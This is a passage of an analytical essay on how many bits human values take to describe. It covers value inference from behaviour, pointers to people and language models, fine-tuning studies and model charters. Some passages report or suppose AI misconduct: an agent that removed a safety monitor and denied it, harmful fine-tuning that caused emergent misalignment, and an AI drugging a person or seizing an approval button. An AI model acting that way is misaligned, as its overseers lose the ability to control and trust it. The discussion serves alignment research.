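| follows the values, except when full, when it does the opposite | buying is better when hungry, walking past when full | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The values can take anything from no bits to two, which is as many as the behaviour itself. They could take a billion, since a planner that ignores values would produce the same purchases from any reward function. The friends' account, in the last row, takes one bit more than the shortest pairs because it includes the fact that buying chocolate when he's full is a mistake, which the man's behaviour doesn't reveal.

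### Why choosing the simplest pair doesn't help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest, eliminates most of the silly ones, but it doesn't eliminate the indifferent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R), and show that the three strange pairs are all close to the minimum.

The result depends on the programming language, since a rigged language could describe the friends' account in a single bit. It therefore assumes a "reasonable" language. One can turn any pair into any of the three strange pairs for the same behaviour, or reverse the signs of both its parts. A language is c-reasonable if none of these changes lengthens the shortest description by more than c bits. Ordinary languages should meet this condition for a fairly small c, because each change takes only a short program.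 The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far.

The proof has four steps:

1. Let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π.
2. Run p on R, which produces π.
3. Build the indifferent pair from π. In a c-reasonable language, its length is at most K(p, R) + c.
4. No compatible pair is shorter than K(p, R), so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum.

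The same steps work for the greedy pair and the double negative.

Reversing the signs in any other pair adds just as little to the description length. Let −p be the planner that reverses the signs of a reward function and then applies p. If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair also fits. For example, a mother who loves her children and usually treats them well can also be described as hating them but being so bad at acting on her hatred that she looks after them. In a c-reasonable language, the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits. The difference may be close to zero, since a program that searches for the lowest score needn't be any longer than one that searches for the highest.

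Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Choosing the pair with the simplest values gives the indifferent pair, and choosing the one with the simplest planner gives the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, doesn't solve it either, because a pair like the one in the second row of the table can be indifferent in some situations and greedy in others, and so divide the bits in any proportion.

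Another idea is to penalise slow programs. Armstrong and Mindermann considered two measures that add a penalty for running time to the length of the program. The indifferent pair does well on both, since it takes hardly longer to run than the policy. The other two pairs also do well if the planner can read the reward function's source code, though Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. The planner can then recognise the policy inside the reward function and run it just once, whereas the greedy pair would otherwise seem to run it once for every action it considers.

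### Is the pair people would accept any longer?

These results show that strange pairs are nearly as short as possible, but they don't show that a sensible pair is longer. If the friends' account were the shortest by 20 bits, Occam's razor would strongly favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is well above the minimum length, but their arguments for this are informal.

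One argument is that a reasonable pair has to describe people's biases in detail. In a 2004 experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to explain why the effect varies and by how much. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and in a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambling, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. Choosing one of these judgements takes information that isn't in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to read values from behaviour, without success.

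Critics have replied that a reasonable pair of values and planner can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, which is also very complex. Similarly, most physicists expect real laws and initial conditions to give a shorter description of the universe's history than a strange pair with no initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens.

The disagreement is clearer with a symbol for the mistakes. Let b be a list of the mistakes in a person's behaviour, according to some pair. Anyone who has the pair can work out both π and b, so, ignoring small terms,

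K(p, R) ≥ K(π) + K(b|π).

The shortest compatible pair has a length of about K(π). The reasonable pair is therefore longer by at least about K(b|π), the information that someone who already knows the behaviour would need to identify the mistakes.

This can be close to zero. Suppose the man faces 1,000 situations instead of two. A 20-bit rule about hunger gives his preferences in all of them, but he acts against it in 50, with no pattern. Stating the number of exceptions takes ten bits, and identifying them takes 283. With three bits for the kind of planner, the friends' account takes 316 bits, compared with 1,000 for a plain list of his actions. Anyone who looked for the shortest description of his behaviour would probably find the rule, and so recognise the 50 exceptions as mistakes.

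Even then, choosing the simplest account doesn't determine how complex his values are. An indifferent planner can contain the same rule and exceptions, also in 316 bits. The values take 20 bits in the friends' account, none in the indifferent pair and 313 in the greedy pair.

Human mistakes often have a pattern, which makes them harder to identify. If all 50 lapses happen at kiosks next to the platform, a second short rule covers them: he buys chocolate there even when he isn't hungry. This rule could describe either a value or a mistake. Specifying which takes one bit, and that bit can't be inferred from his behaviour. If a person's behaviour followed 1,000 such rules, classifying them would take up to 1,000 bits. The conjecture is therefore plausible for systematic mistakes, although the extra length could be tiny compared with the genome. The sign reversal is a more serious problem for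 Occam's razor, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person only by how they act in each situation. But scientists can also study the brain, and the brains of two people who behave identically may work differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely combination of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better cards. This decision alone can't show which explanation is right. Someone who could read her program could tell, because one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would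 estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half.

This works only if the observer knows what each part of the program represents, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. One possible boundary between values and planner is the division between the brain's innate steering system and its learning system. Evidence about how hunger neurons work would also rule out an indifferent planner as an account of how a mouse finds food. But the man's liking for sugar comes from his steering system, while his wish to eat less chocolate depends on what he has learned about health. Counting only the steering system as his values makes that wish part of the planner. Brain evidence can show where each motive comes from, but someone still has to decide which motives count as his values.

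### Shared assumptions about mistakes

People regularly guess each other's motives, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a value or a mistake. One might be that if someone regularly regrets a purchase the next morning, the purchase was probably a mistake. Without such an assumption, the man's regret is no evidence of a mistake, because his complaints about chocolate are just more behaviour that the planner has to fit.

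This seems the most promising reply, but the assumptions add to the length of the description. Ruling out the three strange pairs by name would take only a few bits, but others almost as strange would replace them. The assumption about regret, like the short statement of hedonism, would also be much longer when written for a computer. And where people disagree, as they do about the gambling puzzle, someone has to choose whose assumptions to use.

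### When the observer knows part of the planner

In practice, researchers assume a particular kind of planner and leave only some details open. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys these methods in economics and computer science. Even with a fairly rational planner, behaviour doesn't generally determine people's preferences, beliefs and patience together. Rawat and Rust count 11 unknowns behind the behaviour of an agent with two states and two actions, but the behaviour supplies only two numbers. The logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that always fits perfectly. It closely resembles the greedy pair's reward for whatever the person does.

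If the observer knows the planner, however, watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because their observer doesn't know the planner, even though it already knows what the person would do in every environment.

The methods can be useful without finding anyone's true values. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Its preference function has 360 million adjustable numbers, which take up 1.44 gigabytes at 32 bits each, nearly twice the size of one copy of the human genome. This is only an upper limit on the information needed to describe the preferences, and much of it may describe particular roads.

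A slightly wrong planner can lead to badly wrong values. Suppose someone takes £10 today instead of £11 next week. If the observer's model leaves out impatience, the observer has to explain the choice by some other value, such as a dislike of next week's money. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. A common alternative assumes that people make mistakes at random, but serious ones less often. It can be wrong about how random people are, but about nothing else, and still rank all policies correctly. If the aim is only to find the best policy, it tolerates any planner that takes the best action more often than any other.

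Skalse and Abate also show that values inferred under one level of patience can be as wrong as possible under another, even if the two levels are almost the same. Small changes in how the environment works can have the same effect. These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which more accurate models of human choice reduced the errors.

People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's choices get close to the best on average, it can learn the favourite but not how much the viewer likes everything else. It can learn the rest if it makes the stronger assumption that the viewer chooses each kind of film with a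 probability that depends on how good it seems, and that these impressions become accurate over time.

Experiments can distinguish some planners that look alike. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, but the user notices only half of the successes. That user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the true success rates can only guess which user it is watching.

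Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to detect with an experiment. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures can distinguish these users with high confidence. The same test can't detect the user who misses half the successes, because that user notices every failure. The method also needs a short list of possible planners. No experiment on behaviour can distinguish a pair of values and planner from its sign-reversed version, since both predict the same action in every situation.

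### What a figure for values leaves out

A figure for the complexity of human values means little without a specified planner. In the example with 1,000 situations, the man's values take no bits, 20 bits or 313 bits, depending on the planner, and each of these planners fits everything he does. Figures are comparable only if they use the same planner, and the accounting rule applies to the planner as it does to any other decoder.

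The genome bound avoids part of this problem, because DNA limits the innate parts of the planner and the values together, wherever someone draws the line between them. But the bound includes a constant, c, for the length of the instruction that picks the values out of the finished person, and normative assumptions belong in that instruction. If the instruction only has to classify a thousand rules, c is negligible compared with the genome. But an instruction that has to reproduce human judgement about what counts as a mistake could be long, and no one has written one out.

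## Short descriptions that point to humans, to texts or to a trained model

A pointer is a description that says where to find something instead of spelling it out. For example, "the recipe on page 212 of my grandmother's notebook" identifies the recipe for anyone who has the notebook, however elaborate the recipe is. A pointer to human judgement could be short, even though an instruction that reproduces that judgement may have to be long.

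The length of a pointer is the cost of locating something in data that the decoder already has. If x is at one of N places in the data y, then

K(x|y) ≤ log₂ N + c,

where c covers the instruction for reading out whatever is there. About eight billion people are alive, so 33 bits can single out one of them, along with everything that person cares about. Those 33 bits are useless to a decoder that has no access to the person.

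Pointing to something in a body of data saves bits only if it appears earlier than it would by chance. An endless record of coin tosses contains every possible text, but a given text of 1,000 bits typically first appears after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tosses. The number giving its starting position is then about 1,000 bits long, so pointing to the text takes about as many bits as sending it.

### Pointing into a simulated universe

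A program could in principle use no data about humans. It would simulate the universe from the laws of physics and read off the values of the creatures at the right place and time. The earlier estimate for growing a person allowed 10 to 100 kilobytes for physics and chemistry. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so choosing one cubic metre and one second takes about 326 bits. On these figures, the description would be hundreds of times shorter than the conserved part of the genome.

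The sum leaves out the bits needed to account for chance. If random events helped to produce humans, a simulation in which they turned out differently might contain no humans. The program could simulate every possible history, but the pointer would then have to specify which one to use. If one history in 2ⁿ contains creatures with our values, specifying it takes about n bits, and nobody knows n. The sum also leaves out the instructions for reading values out of a simulated person, which face the same difficulty in telling values from mistakes as any other attempt to infer a person's values.

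In his encyclopedia entry, Yudkowsky allows that a short description of this kind might exist, such as a 100-state machine that re-runs evolution until it finds a species like humanity. Naming one species out of a hundred billion takes 37 bits, so the machine and the species number together would take under 1,800 bits. But nobody could know the number without running the machine. A test for resemblance to humanity could replace the number, but that test might be long. Yudkowsky excludes the machine for its running time and its cruelty, neither of which affects the length of the description.

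The LessWrong essay *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* imagines a less extravagant simulation, in which whole human societies are simulated from the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, and some facts about chemistry and climate. This information comes to about ten gigabytes, and the essay suggests that the true limit could be one or two orders of magnitude lower. Researchers could then study the simulated people until their values were clear. The essay doesn't rely on this, because an AI only slightly cleverer than people couldn't run the simulation and would need the values in a form it could use.

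### Measures that charge for time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory of computational difficulty, proposed a measure that charges for it. For a program p that prints x in t steps, Levin's measure Kt(x) is the smallest possible value of

|p| + log₂ t.

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit. The logarithm comes from the time a blind search would take if it ran every program at once and gave each one half as much time as a program one bit shorter. A program of length L that needs t steps would finish after roughly 2ᴸ × t total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ t.

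Counting running time can add surprisingly few bits to a description. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far. If a computer could simulate each operation in one step, simulating the universe's whole history would add 399 bits, about as many as 50 letters of ordinary text. But an ordinary computer might have to track every quantum possibility separately. Lloyd estimated that the universe holds about 10⁹⁰ bits, and if the simulation took around 2 to the power of 10⁹⁰ steps, they would add about 10⁹⁰ bits. The invariance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes into account the length of an interpreter but not how slowly it runs.

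A stricter approach is to set a limit on the number of steps and find the shortest program that finishes within it. A machine that does a billion billion steps a second would take about 30,000 years to reach a limit of 10³⁰ steps, and no step-by-step simulation of the universe would come close to finishing by then. Yudkowsky's condition that the computation must be workable is more like this kind of limit than like Levin's measure.

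Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, measures how long it takes to compute an object from a short description. An object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is within a few bits of the shortest such program in length. A sequence that repeats 0001 is shallow. So is a record of coin tosses, because its shortest program contains the record and prints it. A deep object has a short description, but every description that short takes a very long time to unpack.

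Human values could be deep in Bennett's sense. They might follow from a few kilobytes of physics and a few billion years of computation, while any description a computer could use within a day takes megabytes. Nobody can establish this, since it would require knowing the length of the shortest program. But Bennett proved that a fast and simple process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with very low probability. If human values are deep, anyone who wants a usable description quickly has to start from something that the slow computation has already produced, such as living people, their books, or a model trained on those books.

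### Pointing to what people would decide

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. An English reader can take this in from one sentence. A programmer would still have to settle:

- whose wishes count, and whether that includes children, animals and people not yet born;
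- which facts and arguments people would hear, and in what order;
- how far a person can change before the conclusions stop being that person's own;
- what to do where people would still disagree.

Choosing among written options takes few bits. Ten arguments can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so picking one order takes 22 bits. Most of the description's length would probably come from defining the operations, such as what it means for a particular brain to "know more" and stay the same person.

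Yudkowsky's side of the argument has accepted that a pointer of this kind could be short. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a passage from the reference site Arbital about a rule that would output human values after learning from all the available evidence. According to the passage, the shortest such rule is plausibly much shorter than the shortest direct description of the values, but as of 2017 critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one.

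One attempt at a formal rule was indirect normativity, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2012. It defines an AI's goal as the result of a thought experiment:

1. Record detailed data about one person's brain and behaviour.
2. Take all the programs that reproduce the record, and give more weight to the shorter ones. Together they serve as a model of the person.
3. Imagine the modelled person in a simple virtual room, with an unlimited computer and as much time as they want.
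4. Treat whatever goal the person finally writes down as the AI's goal.

The AI wouldn't have to run any of this. It would act on its best guess about the outcome, as someone can bet on a chess game without playing it out.

Christiano's version leaves much less open than extrapolated volition does, because the person in the room decides whose wishes count and how to combine them. That person also works out which of their own habits are values and which are mistakes, so nobody outside the room needs a theory of the planner. The record makes up most of the description's length. If it takes up a gigabyte, the mathematics might add a few pages.

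The weak step is using short programs to model the person. The programs' weights depend on the reference machine, and the shortest program that fits the record may not behave like a person in new circumstances. Christiano later suggested that some short programs might describe other universes whose inhabitants deliberately reproduce the record to influence anyone who relies on it. Specifying which person to record takes only 33 bits, but two people given unlimited time might write down different goals.

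### An estimate from books

Most proposals for pointing to records rely on things people have written. *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates how much information an AI would need before people could reasonably trust it to do something like curing cancer without doing terrible harm on the way. Its estimate is 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes (100 megabytes to a terabyte), which fits on a USB stick.

The lower figure comes from zookeeping. Zookeepers keep most animals alive without analysing their genomes, mainly by reading what earlier keepers learned from their failures. The essay's guess is that a competent AI could look after one species with ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and another ten on veterinary medicine, about 100 megabytes of text or up to a gigabyte with pictures. For comparison, a handful of good books on raising children, perhaps ten megabytes, can noticeably improve how well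 parents do, so the essay puts everything parents have learned about parenting at roughly 100 megabytes. It assumes that instinct contributes less than learning, because people with bad parents often struggle as parents themselves.

The essay's higher figure is based on a hypothetical library of 100 large books on each of 100 subjects, such as medicine, ecology and sociology. These 10,000 books would take up about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with plenty of illustrations.

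These figures cover only what an AI needs at the start, before it goes on learning. According to the essay, a finished account of human values would probably be "truly vast" in any form less compressed than the genome. The lower figure is also only enough for an AI to give people the standard of care that zoo animals get. Whether people should accept such a rough description depends on how much error they can tolerate.

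The estimate seems high for the decoder it assumes. The AI can already read, and it has a copy of the internet and a language model that can predict how people would react. The essay leaves these out of the count because people will build them whether or not they care about safety. But an AI with access to that much text presumably has most of the 10,000 books, so the message only needs to name them. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. Choosing 10,000 of them takes about 151,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes, which is about one five-millionth the size of the books themselves. The essay similarly suggests that a bibliography and some way of translating the books into the AI's own concepts could replace much of the data.

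One commenter concluded that human values are much less complex for someone who already has a snapshot of the internet, and that this lower complexity is the relevant one for an AI whose goals have been shaped by such data. The commenter didn't give a number. A pointer to the internet has to be longer than "the internet", because the internet also contains fraud, cruelty and bad advice. It has to specify which parts to follow or how to weigh them, and a list of trusted books is one crude way to do that.

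### A language model as the decoder

Language models can now read pointers written in English, which previously only people could decode. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier discussed telling an AI to adopt good values as soon as it was clever enough to understand them. He objected that programmers would have to write that English sentence in code, with "no ghost in the machine" to know what they meant.

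Barnett argued in 2023 that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. The argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, the problem of distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones for an AI. Barnett collected passages in which MIRI's writers treated this problem as difficult. Arbital named the complexity of value as a central difficulty. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic portrayal of AI.

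GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, generally did what users meant, unlike the broom, and its answers to ethical questions were usually reasonable. Barnett thought it was on the way to rating outcomes about as well as an average person. Anyone could also ask it and read the answer, which mattered because an AI that understood human values in private might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AIs not to understand them.

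Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's essay that the hard part is shaping what an AI wants, and that predicting what people approve of had never been the difficulty. Because human values are complex, builders have to get something complex into the AI's preferences, which Yudkowsky considered harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. On this view, a model's skill at prediction helps about as much as smooth ball bearings help someone building a perpetual-motion machine. Soares likewise recalled the past argument as being that an AI could of course work out human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that the difficulty was making it care.

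Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early, but asked how that would help. One participant suggested making AIs reason in text, which people can read. Bensinger doubted that this solved a major part of the problem. Yudkowsky thought it would be unwise to put a model's predictions of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence, and preferred to aim for concepts such as low impact on the world. He said that these aren't in the training data because humans don't have those values. Someone replied that they must be in the data, because people write about them.

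Another participant restated Barnett's position in terms of bits. A program can now include the instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good", which is a very short message that points to roughly human values. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. One reply was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Barnett's supporters thought this comparison was unfair because a stranger lacks context and can't keep up with a fast machine, while builders could make a language model part of the AI itself.

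A short pointer to human values leaves out the size of the model that interprets it. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so for an ordinary computer without the model, the message is a 200-gigabyte description with a short instruction attached. Most of those gigabytes have nothing to do with values. The success of language models lowers the conditional complexity K(v|M), where M is a model that companies have built anyway, and Barnett's argument depends only on this. The models' success doesn't show that human values are simple or refute the complexity-of-value thesis.

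In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what an AI has to want and implies nothing about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. Barnett responded that a readable function for rating outcomes would make the remaining task easier, because an AI would only have to care about that function, which a program can refer to briefly. Yudkowsky replied that the function has to exist physically somewhere, and that if it is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett expected that supervisors could stay in control, since checking an answer tends to be easier than producing it.

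The two sides largely agree that a capable model makes human values easy to locate, but they disagree about how much of the original problem that removes. A commenter on Barnett's essay gave a good reason for caution: a better model makes every goal easier to point to. Suppose that training tends to produce goals with short descriptions, and that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. If human values take 40 bits to point to and "say whatever gets approval" takes 30, the wrong goal is about 1,000 times as likely. If a better model cuts those figures to 20 and 10, the odds stay the same. Training may not work this way, but if it does, only the difference between the two description lengths affects the odds.

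Evidence about what models do has also been mixed. Barnett wrote a year later that language models usually carry out instructions as users intend, and saw no reason to change the argument. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The false denial is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of instructions.

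### How few numbers change a model's conduct

A small signal can have a large effect on something that already contains the machinery to respond. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gives the example of animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. It takes one bit to say whether the weather is cold, and the cold doesn't contain information about how to make a fur coat. Another species exposed to the same cold may not grow one.

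Researchers have measured something similar in language models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further. A large model stores its numbers in rectangular tables. A table with 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns contains about 71 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change each one independently. A rank-one adapter instead adds a table made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Describing that table takes only 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 numbers, or 38 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

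Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine. The models then began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause this in a model with 14 billion parameters. John Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, needed a much smaller change for mathematics. They rewarded a model with about eight billion parameters for correct answers, adjusting just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, and it then solved 91% of the problems in a well-known test of school arithmetic. Training on worked solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same result.

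An adapter's size is an upper limit on the information needed to change a model's behavior, for a decoder that already includes the model and the adapter's location in it. In the second experiment, the model had already learned arithmetic and the 26 bytes made it use what it had learned, so arithmetic can't be said to take 26 bytes to describe. In the first experiment, a small adapter made the model worse, so a small adapter shouldn't be treated as evidence that good values are simple. Both experiments also test behavior on a limited set of questions, and two models that answer them identically may behave differently elsewhere.

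A participant in the discussion of *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* suspects that a few directions inside a model capture most of what people mean by goodness. A direction is a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker, and the most important one would be the general "goodness" direction found in studies of harmful fine-tuning. If each direction consists of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits, 20 of them would take about 205 kilobytes, but no one has measured how many directions this would take. Even if the conjecture is correct, the directions can only be interpreted using the model they belong to.

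Human feedback can also be measured in bits. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained partly on people's rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers takes at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings contained no more than about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. People also wrote sample answers, which added information, but the total is still tiny compared with the text used to pretrain the model.

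### The length of a written charter

AI companies now also write down how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a charter for its Claude models of roughly 23,000 words, or about 138,000 characters. At the 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character that Kolmogorov reported for literature, it contains 124,000 to 193,000 bits, or about 16 to 24 kilobytes. This size can't be meaningfully compared with the similar lower estimates for Byrnes's pseudocode for the hypothalamus, because the charter is meant for a reader of English and the pseudocode for a developing brain.

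OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. Its October 2026 revision shows how the length of a charter depends on the reader. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models become more capable, they need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The company reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Their names fit into 100 characters, while Frankena's list of things people value takes 600.

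The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version with one section on being warm and empathetic and another on when to use formatting such as bullet points and code snippets. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. Similarly, OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their written instructions for that model "to avoid bloated context".

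If a model can now work out a suitable style without being told, the information is in the model and only the message has become shorter, so this doesn't show that good conduct has a shorter description than people thought. The Spec as a whole may not have become shorter, either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and counted several new pages on how to use context, along with a new section on supporting human oversight.

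Mowshowitz also objects to some of the cuts. The old Spec had sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and OpenAI reduced both as part of removing style guidance, but Mowshowitz doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style. The disagreement is partly about how the decoder, here the model, would behave without the deleted lines. If it would behave the same way, nothing is lost, but if a line was changing its behavior, deleting that line loses information.

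Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. How much information an example provides depends on how surprising its answer is to the reader. Being told the right answer provides only 0.07 bits to a model that would have given it 95% of the time anyway, compared with a full bit if the model considered two answers equally likely. A long charter full of easy examples may therefore give a capable model very little information.

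A charter's length limits the complexity of the conduct it describes only if the model follows the charter. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is trying new training methods to teach the values behind the document. Anything those methods add to the model is also part of the decoder.

Much of the Spec is a pointer to living people. Faithfulness to human intent means working out what a particular user wants from earlier conversations and other context. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec allows a model to consider what the user might think after reflection and to raise it with them, for example by suggesting they may regret sending an angry email. Extrapolated volition would let a machine act on its prediction of where that reflection would lead, whereas the Spec leaves the decision to the user. The model therefore keeps receiving information about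 what people want for as long as they use it, and none of that information is included in the charter's length.

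## How many bits a good-enough description needs

Every charter leaves out some of what people care about, but a description can leave out a lot and still be useful. Even the complexity-of-value thesis is about achieving enough of the possible value, which Yudkowsky says could be 90%, or even 20%.

Let v be a person's values, and let L(y) be the share of the attainable value that someone loses by acting on a description y instead of on v. The complexity of values at tolerance e is the length of the shortest description whose use loses at most e:

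Kₑ(v) = min { K(y) : L(y) ≤ e }.

Raising e can only lower this number, so a lower limit on the exact complexity isn't a lower limit on Kₑ.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi study this quantity for any object and many measures of error in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. They prove that the curve of bits against error can take almost any shape, depending on the object. Of two objects with the same exact complexity, one may need only a few bits once a small error is allowed, while the other needs many bits until the allowed error is large. Knowing the exact complexity of human values therefore wouldn't be enough to determine Kₑ.

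Their work adapts rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of compression that loses some detail, as when a sound file omits frequencies nobody can hear. Shannon's rate-distortion function, as defined in *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), is the smallest average number of bits that keeps the expected error below a chosen limit. For decisions, the natural measure of error is lost reward. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) points out that few bits can then be enough even if identifying the exact best action would take infinitely many. For example, specifying someone's ideal room temperature exactly might take endless decimal places, but picking the nearest of 20 one-degree steps takes about 4.3 bits.

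Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, shows that a description needs to keep only the details that change the best action to avoid any loss. In Walsh's example, a system is 90% confident in two cases, but in one of them the evidence comes from a fragile source. Acting is worth 0.50 with the sound source and −0.10 with the fragile one, while checking first is worth 0.35 either way. If the cases are equally common, a system that can't tell them apart should always check, and it does 0.075 worse on average than one that can. One bit about the source removes that loss, but the description can omit the bit if the loss is tolerable.

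### Shopping with part of a ranking

Suppose a friend goes shopping for the person who ranked 20 fruits, and the ranking has no pattern. The exact order takes 61 bits. But if the friend is buying one fruit and the shop stocks all 20, they need only the name of the favourite, which takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If as many as two fruits might be sold out, the friend needs the first three in order, which have 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possibilities and take about 12.7 bits. In both cases the friend buys the same fruit as they would with the full ranking. They need the whole order only if as many as 18 fruits might be missing.

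If any of the five favourites would do, the number of bits saved depends on whether the friend wants a guarantee of getting one. For a guarantee, they can agree in advance on a list of 16 fruits. The list leaves out only four fruits, so it must include at least one favourite, and picking from 16 takes four bits. Picking from a list of four takes only two bits, but for 28% of possible rankings that list includes no favourite.

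The answer also depends on how one measures loss. Wang, Mazumdar and Wornell (2014), in *Compression in the Space of Permutations*, compare several measures, one of which amounts to counting the pairs of items in the wrong order. Twenty fruits make 190 pairs. A sender can save bits by sorting the fruits into groups, from best to worst, and leaving each group in alphabetical order:

| Message | Bits | Average number of pairs in the wrong order |
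|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 95 |
| two groups of ten | 17.5 | 45 |
| four groups of five | 33.4 | 20 |
| ten groups of two | 51.1 | 5 |
| exact order | 61.1 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, for very long lists, this kind of grouping is about as good as any method. Grouping also saves more on long lists. Sorting 10,000 items into 100 equal groups puts at most 1% of pairs in the wrong order and shortens the message by 44%.

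The 4.3-bit message does very poorly by this measure, because it settles only the 19 pairs that include the favourite and leaves about 85 of the others wrong. Yet it contains all the information someone needs to buy a single fruit.

### How hard someone optimises the description

Now suppose the person likes sugar, and the friend has the six-bit instruction to sort by sugar content. Among 20 fruits, the instruction leads to something the person enjoys. But a confectioner who can make any food and follows the same instruction serves a bowl of pure sugar. Because the confectioner has more options, the one with the most sugar is now a bad choice.

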